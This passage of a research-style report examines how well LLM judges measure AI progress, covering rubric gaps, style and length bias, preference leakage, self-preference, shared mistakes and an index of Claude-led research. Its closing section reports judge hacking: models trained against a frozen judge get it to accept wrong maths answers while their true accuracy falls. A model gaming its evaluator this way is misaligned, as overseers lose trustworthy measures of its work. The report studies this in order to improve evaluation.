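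They compared the predictors by AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a text people preferred above one they did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The gap is the share of predictable preference that the criteria miss:

gap = (AUC of trained model − AUC of criteria) ÷ (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The criteria therefore missed about 43% of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.127 of 0.292). Creative writing and peer review had the largest gaps of the seven fields, at 34% to 39%. In mathematics, the gap ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on the task.

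Spangher and colleagues tested whether poorly written criteria could explain the gap. Increasing the number of criteria for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. Across all tasks, they estimated that ideal prompts would add at most 0.05 and an ideal judge at most 0.031. They also tried to remove misleading cues that the trained model might have used, such as the time of posting. They do not claim to have proved that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge, which people share but struggle to put into words.

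The gap also depended on whose preferences the researchers were predicting. The criteria predicted experts' choices for lists of the best stories as well as the trained model did. In peer review, the criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. A judge with a good rubric may therefore reproduce an editor's choices better than the public's. These results don't compare judges with professional writers marking model-written stories, because the evidence on fiction comes from votes and published selections.

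When the criteria and the trained model picked different stories as the best response to a prompt, the trained model's pick was 1.5 times as likely as the criteria's to be the readers' favourite. For acceptances in peer review, the trained model's pick was 2.1 times as likely to be right.

A judge limited to stated criteria can measure only the progress that those criteria cover. If half of a new model's improvement in writing lies outside the rubric, the judge will measure only the other half. The 43% gap describes differences between texts written by people, and successive models may differ from one another in other ways, so a judge would not necessarily miss 43% of progress.

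Criteria can also make progress look too fast. Spangher and colleagues had models write 7,236 stories and ranked them with both predictors. The criteria ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the trained model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A new model that wrote more dramatic plots in equally flat prose would score higher on the criteria, even if readers liked its stories no better. Whether the criteria understate or overstate a trend depends on which qualities improve fastest.

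On HealthBench and PRBench, the experts and the judges graded answers against the same criteria, so good agreement shows that a judge applied the criteria properly, not that they cover everything that makes an answer good. GDPval's experts instead chose the better deliverable overall, and often considered structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness. That freedom may be one reason they agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

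### When the experts may be wrong

Experts can miss superior work too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI had written the two papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They consider the papers too poor for these factors to have changed the verdict, but the same factors could easily change the verdict on a strong paper that solved the problem in an unfamiliar way.

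Chehbouni and colleagues raise a more general doubt about researchers' use of human ratings of text as the gold standard. Researchers often define the criteria vaguely or not at all, so two people asked to rate "fluency" may rate different things. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain.

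The accuracy of a judge's trend depends partly on whether the judge misses the same things the experts miss. If both fail to recognize an unfamiliar kind of excellent work, their agreement stays high while both sets of scores level off. If only the experts fail to recognize it, a judge that scores the work correctly looks too generous. An agreement rate can't distinguish a judge that has become better than the experts from one that gives high scores to polished nonsense.

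In some fields, later outcomes offer an independent check, since a paper that reviewers rejected can become widely cited. But different outcomes also measure different things. Spangher and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation (0.47) between the criteria that predicted citations and those that predicted prizes. The same judge could therefore look too harsh by one measure and too generous by the other.

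## Tests of whether style raises scores

A judge can also disagree with an expert because it gives higher scores for length, layout or tone. Researchers can test for this with a perturbation study, in which they make an answer longer, better formatted or more confident without changing its content, so any change in the score comes from style. These rewrites may not resemble the ways real models differ. In an observational study, researchers leave the answers alone and compare judges' scores for many models with an independent measure of quality. The effect of style can be hard to isolate here because a model that writes longer answers may also be more capable.

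### Judges' preferences and measures of knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used both designs to examine Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an earlier version of GPT-4. For eight leading models, the scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that don't rely on a judge's preferences.

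These figures show a weak relationship between judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, though eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that there is no correlation is too strong. Human votes also correlated with the two collections at only 0.65 and 0.68, so part of the mismatch comes from what people prefer.

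The researchers then combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test small Llama 3 models before and after preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model's answers more like those graders preferred. The table shows the scores for models that had started from three different sets of training data.

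| Starting data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 |

The judge's score for the Magpie model more than doubled, but the model's knowledge declined slightly. The scores compare stages in training one model, not successive releases. Still, a chart of Arena-Hard-Auto scores alone would show a large advance, while the other measures show a small and mixed one.

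To see how judges weigh different qualities, the researchers asked four of them for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. The style verdict correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style decided the overall verdict, because a judge that preferred an answer for other reasons may have rated its style higher too.

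A perturbation test on the same benchmark gives better evidence. Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of the Magpie model's answers, and its score from GPT-4o mini fell by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered the score by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The compressed answers may have lost explanations that readers would want, but a penalty for brevity almost five times as large as the penalty for a false statement is hard to defend. The researchers caution that other judge benchmarks may behave differently.

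### Estimating a score at equal style

If a judge rewards length, researchers can try to estimate how it would have scored answers of equal length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. They fitted a regression to the verdicts, which in outline is:

log-odds of a win = difference between the models + length effect × difference in length + effect of the question's difficulty

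An answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from further padding. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested the effect of answer length by instructing GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. When the win rates were adjusted to estimate the result at equal length, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

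The published win rates show what the adjustment does to gains between generations.

| Older and newer model | Change in average length | Raw gain, in points | Gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4 Turbo | +49% | 27.9 | 14.7 |
| Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus | +30% | 11.8 | 12.2 |

Adjusting for length removes nearly half of OpenAI's gain. Anthropic's gain hardly changes, even though its newer model also wrote longer answers, because the adjustment adds about 11 points to both Claude models. However, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the opponent, so any preference for its own answers remains in both columns.

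Chatbot Arena uses a similar method for human votes, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists.

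With style held equal, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already described GPT-4o mini's distinctive style of lists and frequent line breaks.

Controlling for style can also make progress look larger. In the original ranking, an August 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was nine places above the April version. With style controlled, the gap was 16 places, because the April version dropped from 11th to 18th. Ranks are only a coarse measure of the gain, however.

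### Newer perturbation tests

The early MT-Bench experiments used judges from 2023, and later judges differ in what they reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without adding facts. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

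| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards brevity, but its score of −0.12 was based on only 50 pairs and could be chance. The judges did recognise real differences in completeness. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges chose the full version at least 88% of the time.

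Some judges may have moved from rewarding length to penalizing it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which assign answers numerical scores for use in training, on school word problems. It reports that the older DeBERTa model picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise, one of them by 25 points. Replacing the judge partway through a series could therefore cause long answers to lower a model's score instead of raising it.

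*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test set, JudgeBiasBench, in which style conflicts with quality. It starts with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For the length test, a model expanded the worse answer and trimmed the better one. This made 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts wrong, compared with 31% for o4-mini and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the test used attractive formatting instead, the shares were 41%, 14% and 22%.

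These rates overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change for no systematic reason. Across all 12 kinds of alteration in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by about 22 points.

The choice of test pairs works in the opposite direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues kept a length pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer, which left 291 of the 500 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the judges that favoured padding in Soumik's test, so this filter probably removed many of the pairs in which length would have swayed a judge most.

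The most reassuring results come from tests in which judges score each answer on its own instead of comparing answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, altered good answers to 50 questions in 11 ways and had six judges mark them out of 10. With a detailed rubric, GPT-4o gave the original answers 9.12 on average, verbose versions 8.78 and versions with a factual error 4.00. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalized factual errors just as heavily. The relative penalties were similar when the instructions only asked for a score from 1 to 10.

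Gao and colleagues picked questions whose original answers already scored near the top of the scale, so better style could raise the scores only slightly. They also report keeping an altered answer only if GPT-4o had given it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's later average of 4.00 for answers with factual errors. The study supports the claim that good judges notice blatant mistakes, but it is a weak test of whether better style raises the score of a mediocre answer.

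Judges are worse at separating substance from style when the quality of the work is less obvious. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 600 research ideas from machine-learning papers, strengthening or weakening their substance and varying the presentation. Judges scored a plainly written strong idea above an embellished weak one only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the weak idea did not necessarily score higher in the other 45%.

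When a separate program identified the style of each text and warned the judges about it, the success rate rose to 90%. With this help, the judges could apparently tell much of the difference in substance, though the program had been trained on the same kinds of rewrites.

### When a preference for style changes a trend

None of these results shows by itself that judges overstate progress. In pairwise judging, style affects the gap between two generations only through the difference in their styles:

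measured gap = gap in quality + style effect × (style of newer model − style of older model)

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate over the March 2023 GPT-4 corresponds to a lead of about 219 Elo points (a log-odds scale). Its win rate at equal length corresponds to a lead of about 105, so length contributed roughly 114 points. If the next model's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, length would add nothing to the gap between those two models, and progress would seem to slow even if quality kept improving at the same rate.

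In absolute scoring, a polished style can also make later gains look smaller once all new models share it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones when the writing is plain. When the writing is polished, it accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 50% of wrong ones. Three generations of models have true scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, and only the first writes plainly. Their measured scores are 48%, 77% and 86%. Both true gains are 20 points, but the measured gains are 29 and 9. If all three generations had written plainly, both measured gains would have been 14 points.

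Polish makes the score curve steeper while models are acquiring it and flatter afterwards, because the judge by then accepts more of the older polished model's mistakes. Strong models also tend to make more coherent mistakes, a separate effect that can continue after their style has stopped changing.

### How length and tone have changed

Whether style has steepened actual score trends depends on how models' writing has changed. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and five a year for reasoning models. Growth that fast would give newer models a large advantage with any judge that rewards length. But much of a reasoning model's output is usually reasoning that the judge is not shown, so the answers may have grown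 far less.

The length of answers to simple questions varies widely between models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. The median number of characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer differed by roughly a factor of ten across the models. On the one-line commands, the excess included explanations and formatting that the user did not need. This spread does not show whether newer models write more than older ones, and such prompts provide little evidence about essays or reports, where a model has more room to expand.

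Answers can also get shorter from one version to the next. In the AlpacaEval results, GPT-4's average answer became 17% shorter between its March and June 2023 versions. Its raw win rate fell by 6.3 points, but its win rate adjusted for length fell by 5.1, so about a fifth of the apparent decline came from shorter answers.

The evidence on tone is mostly impressionistic. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* says recent models on Chatbot Arena seem more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, so LMArena added emojis and sentiment to its style controls. If judges also reward that tone, controlling only for length and formatting will leave some of its effect in the measured capability trend.

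### Style as part of quality

Controlling for style may remove real progress from the scores, because a clear, well-organized answer is better than a confusing one with the same facts. AlpacaEval at first had no control for length, because its developers had found that people also prefer longer answers. They added one after some models on the leaderboard gained from the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

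Comparing judges' choices with people's is one way to separate legitimate credit for formatting from error. Two people who compared 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. People may modestly prefer markdown because it is easier to read, but those four judges preferred it much more strongly. But two people are a small sample, and appearance can sway human readers too.

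A regression can also attribute the effect of quality to style. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The length seems to have accompanied ability rather than caused the accuracy, because the extra text was mostly headings, background and undisputed points, and GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest answers, about 990 words. A regression using only length and scores could still attribute some of the more capable models' advantage to length and remove it.

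Dubois and colleagues used an extreme case to show that adjusting for length can inflate a win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-adjusting regression estimated that it would be 25.9% if the answers were equally long, because it attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of the length adjustment reduced the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

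The raw and adjusted gains are therefore best read as measures of different things. GPT-4 Turbo's raw lead of 27.9 points includes all the credit the judge gave its answers for being longer, while the adjusted lead of 14.7 points is calculated as if length deserved none. A curve of how useful people find chatbots' answers should probably include part of the difference, but a curve of knowledge or reasoning should include it only where the extra text contains more knowledge or better reasoning.

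## Judges related to the models they score, and models trained against a judge

Developers often train a new model on answers that a stronger model wrote, and the new model picks up the stronger model's phrasing and layout along with its knowledge. If the stronger model or a closely related one later acts as the judge, it may score the new model's answers higher because their style resembles its own.

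### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name and a formal definition. It occurs when two judges score the same student's answers and:

average score from a judge related to the teacher > average score from an unrelated judge

The two judges must be equally good at assessing quality, since otherwise the difference could come from one judge's mistakes. Under the definition, a judge and teacher are related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family (such as two versions of GPT), or if one inherits from the other through further training or by learning from its outputs.

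To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They chose versions of the students that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included a teacher's text. The teachers then compared the students' answers in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

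The preference leakage score is calculated for two teachers at a time. For each student, it takes:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

The score is the mean excess for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%.

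With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons (an 84-point Elo lead) when its own teacher judges and 38% (an 84-point deficit) when the other teacher does.

GPT-4o and Llama differed little in how they scored each other's students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. Both judges could still be biased. If they give higher scores to the same writing habits, both could overrate both students compared with a model that writes differently, and replacing one judge with the other would not reveal it.

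The score measures disagreement between judges rather than distance from the truth, so Li and colleagues also used comparisons that people had labelled. Some included answers by models that Li and colleagues class as GPT-4's students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The rate of judging errors in the students' favour was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of errors against them. The effect on a real leaderboard was less clear. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, which uses human votes, but the difference and the number of models are both too small to prove much.

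### Close and distant relatives

Li and colleagues varied the relation between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

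In the inheritance tests, a student wrote the training data for a new student, which the original teacher then judged. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step, so a judge can favour a model that was not trained on any of the judge's own text.

The drop within families is harder to interpret. For the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged students of their much newer relatives. Both are weak judges, and a judge whose verdicts are partly random will show less of any preference. The 2.8% figure is therefore poor evidence that an older relative is a safe choice of judge.

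The score also depends on how the student learns from its teacher. Training directly on the teacher's answers produced the score of 23.6%, while training on the teacher's verdicts about pairs of answers produced 5.2%. Showing the student a few of the teacher's answers as examples, without training, produced −2.7%. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other training data, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

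The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. But a small classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry detectable traces. To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. In this test, neutralizing the style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Controlling for style would therefore remove only some of the bias.

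Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. Leakage makes a trend look steeper if newer models learn more from models related to the judge than older ones did. Suppose two models are equally good, but the older one learned from human writing and the newer one from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is the judge and gives the newer model 62% of the wins, a chart will show a false gain of 84 Elo points.

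Leakage can also flatten a trend. In Li and colleagues' tests, the smallest students had the highest leakage scores, perhaps because small models learn mainly the most common features, such as format. If a developer trains successively larger models on the same teacher's answers, the judge may overrate the early ones most.

### One lead under three judges

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change one current model's lead over another. The benchmark tests whether models notice needs that a user has only implied. Its hardest category, Recovery, covers responses given after the user has said that the task is finished. In one dialogue, a user planning an event installation signs off by mentioning that they will load the car after work. A model could politely wish them a safe drive, but a better response would suggest packing in reverse order,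 so that whatever they need first comes out first.

GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria and judged the answers, and GPT-5.5 came first on Recovery. Because both models come from OpenAI, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 re-score seven models' answers on 50 of the 198 dialogues. The table shows GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model, with a partial pass counted as half a pass.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's lead on Recovery, in points |
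|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first under all three judges, but its lead varied by a factor of five. The order of the other models changed somewhat. Rank correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 for the overall scores.

Harfi and colleagues treat the two smaller leads as more conservative, but those leads may not be more accurate. The judges that produced them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, were also among the seven models being scored. If either overrated its own answers, that would have shrunk GPT-5.5's lead. All three judges also applied criteria that GPT-5.4 had written, so changing the judge could not remove any advantage those criteria gave OpenAI's models.

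Human ratings can't show whether GPT-5.4 was especially lenient towards GPT-5.5 either, because the sample included far too few Recovery answers, only about four from each of five models. GPT-5.4 matched the majority of human raters on 29 of 45 items, and was more lenient than the majority on 11 of the other 16.

### When the judge's own answer is better

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. But a judge's preference for its own answers does not establish bias, because those answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker rival's can prefer its own every time without making a mistake.

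*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers to separate warranted from unwarranted self-preference. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The key comparisons were those with exactly one correct answer.

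In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a comparison, that answer was correct 97% of the time, compared with 95% for Llama 3.3 70B. On factual and programming questions, the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%. Most self-preference by strong judges was therefore warranted. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

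Both results can hold because the strong judge was usually the model with the correct answer. Suppose only one of two models is right on each of 100 questions, the judge on 95 and the other model on 5. If the judge picks its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its choices in its own favour (95 of 99) are correct, even though it has rejected 4 of the other model's 5 correct answers.

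Those successes matter most when newer models overtake a frozen judge. Suppose the judge compares each new model's answers with its own, as GPT-4 Turbo does on AlpacaEval. An older model gives the better answer on 5 of the 100 questions where its answer and the judge's differ in quality, and a newer model does so on 70. If the judge prefers its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer is worse, and is otherwise correct, the measured win rate rises from about 1% to 10% instead of from 5% to 70%, so self-preference makes progress look much too slow.

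This example probably exaggerates the effect. Qwen2.5-72B's rivals were mostly weaker, and Stephan and colleagues found that judges often prefer the generally stronger model's answer even when it is wrong. Some of what Chen and colleagues measured may therefore be a preference for convincing answers, whoever wrote them. This fits their finding that the strongest judges favoured their own wrong answers most. If so, a judge could give too much credit, rather than too little, to a newer model whose answers are more convincing than its own.

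The judges were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Models also struggled to judge their own proofs in the experiments described earlier, so it is sensible to leave a judge out of the ranking it produces, though this doesn't help when other models in the ranking make the same mistakes as the judge.

### Shared mistakes

A judge that believes a false answer will accept it from any model, whatever its style or training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how often this happens by measuring the overlap between models' mistakes. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

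similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right and their mistakes are independent, they will choose the same option about 81% of the time. If they actually do so 91% of the time, their similarity is about 0.5. It reaches 1 only if they always agree. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

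Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without reference answers. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an independent measure of their accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the written answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. The judge's scores would therefore have shown a four-point decline from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama, even though multiple-choice accuracy was ten points higher.

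Across all the models, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Accuracy accounts for part of this, since better models tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. It was generally lower for larger judges and lowest for Llama 3.3 70B. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that to prove that similarity raises scores, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

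They also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, so a judge from another company is less independent when the models are strong than when they are weak.

The effect on a trend depends on whether the benchmark's operators replace the judge. If they keep switching to a judge about as strong as the newest models, the judge may share more and more of those models' mistakes. The rate at which it rejects wrong answers, q, would then fall, making the curve steeper. If they keep the same judge, it might have less and less in common with newer models, so q would rise and the curve would be flatter. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability with one another, so their results don't show what happens when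 newer models surpass the judge.

### Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads

One prominent trend from 2026 depends on a developer's models rating work by models of the same family. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the starting share at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March.

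The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Epoch AI describes its list as a first attempt and asks for corrections. At level 3, AI can perform large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 means full autonomy, and Anthropic says Claude has not reached it in any of the work measured.

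Mint reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic says in its own post that it used its models to make the ratings. None of the press accounts gives an error rate for those ratings or compares them with ratings by people outside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. Those evaluators could in principle rate a sample of the same work.

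Even without such a check, the formula for measured scores limits the possible errors. Since the rater classed less than 1% of February's work as led by Claude, it can hardly have misclassified more than about 1% of the work that Claude did not lead. If its error rates were the same in August, the true share that month was at least 25%. If it also missed a fifth of the work that Claude led, the true share was about 32%.

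Constant errors could therefore have made the rise look too small, but not much too large. The rise would be substantially overstated only if the rater became more lenient or the work became harder to classify. The second is realistic, because by August more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and the difference between close direction and supervision may be hard to judge from a Slack thread. If Claude led 15% of the work in August, and the rater recognised 90% of that but also wrongly counted 15% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would show 26%.

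Self-preference is a reason to suspect an error in that direction, but nobody has shown one. The experiments on self-preference tested how models rate the quality of answers, and a model that overrates its own essays may not exaggerate its role in a project. The evidence supports a large rise in the measured share, but the size and direction of any error are unknown.

### Training a model to please a judge

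A model related to its judge has an accidental advantage, and training against the judge can create one directly. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned high rewards. If the reward is a judge's verdict, the model can increase it by giving better answers or by giving wrong answers that the judge accepts. Judge hacking occurs when the judge accepts more of the model's answers without a matching increase in how many are correct.

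*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an important early study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, described a pattern in which training against an imperfect reward first improves true quality and then lowers it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a case in which accuracy did not detectably improve even at the start.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. A frozen judge answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each solution's final answer was correct, without a reference answer and without reasoning first. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes", and training reinforced the solutions that scored above the average for their problem.

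The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 problems that were not in its training data. "Before" is the start of this training and "after" is step 150.

| Judge | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% and 33% | 47% and 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% and 30% | 60% and 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% and 25% | 57% and 91% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% and 21% | 59% and 94% |
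| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% and 11% | 60% and 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% and 9% | 68% and 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33% and 2% | 62% and 100% |

Under Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's verdicts showed a gain of 34 points while the real score fell by 8. Average accuracy across all 12 combinations of model and judge rose by no more than 4 points at any stage, which is about as much as it could vary by chance with 200 problems. Wang does not rule out small gains, and a few individual runs gained more.

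The judges came to accept far more of the wrong answers. Wang set a cut-off at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. With the smaller model and Qwen2.5-3B, the share of wrong answers above this cut-off rose from 27% to 86%, so q fell from 73% to 14%. With Qwen2.5-7B, q fell from 84% to 53%.

Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary errors in fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer.

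Accuracy on the training problems was misleading too. When the smaller model was trained against Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy on them rose from 24% to 39% before falling. During training, a model picks its words partly at random, whereas the test used its most likely answer. Wang found that the random answers had mostly moved closer to what was already the model's most likely answer, so they were right more often even though the model had not learned to solve more problems.

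### Was the judge to blame?

Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, to test whether accuracy had stayed flat because the recipe was too weak to teach these models anything. The larger model then gained 5.4 points on 500 new problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve before. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9).

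The control is therefore inconclusive for the model whose acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%. That model might not have improved with a perfect judge either, so the experiment can't show how much real progress the judge prevented. The judge still erred, because it accepted many more of the model's answers while the model got worse.

Wang also asked whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the gap in ability between judge and model, or on the judge's ability alone. Two judge-model pairs that Wang chose in advance are evidence against the gap explanation. Qwen2.5-3B, as judge, was further ahead of the smaller model than Qwen2.5-7B was of the larger one. If the gap determined the speed, hacking should have come no sooner with Qwen2.5-3B, but by the main threshold it came after about 26 steps instead of 90.

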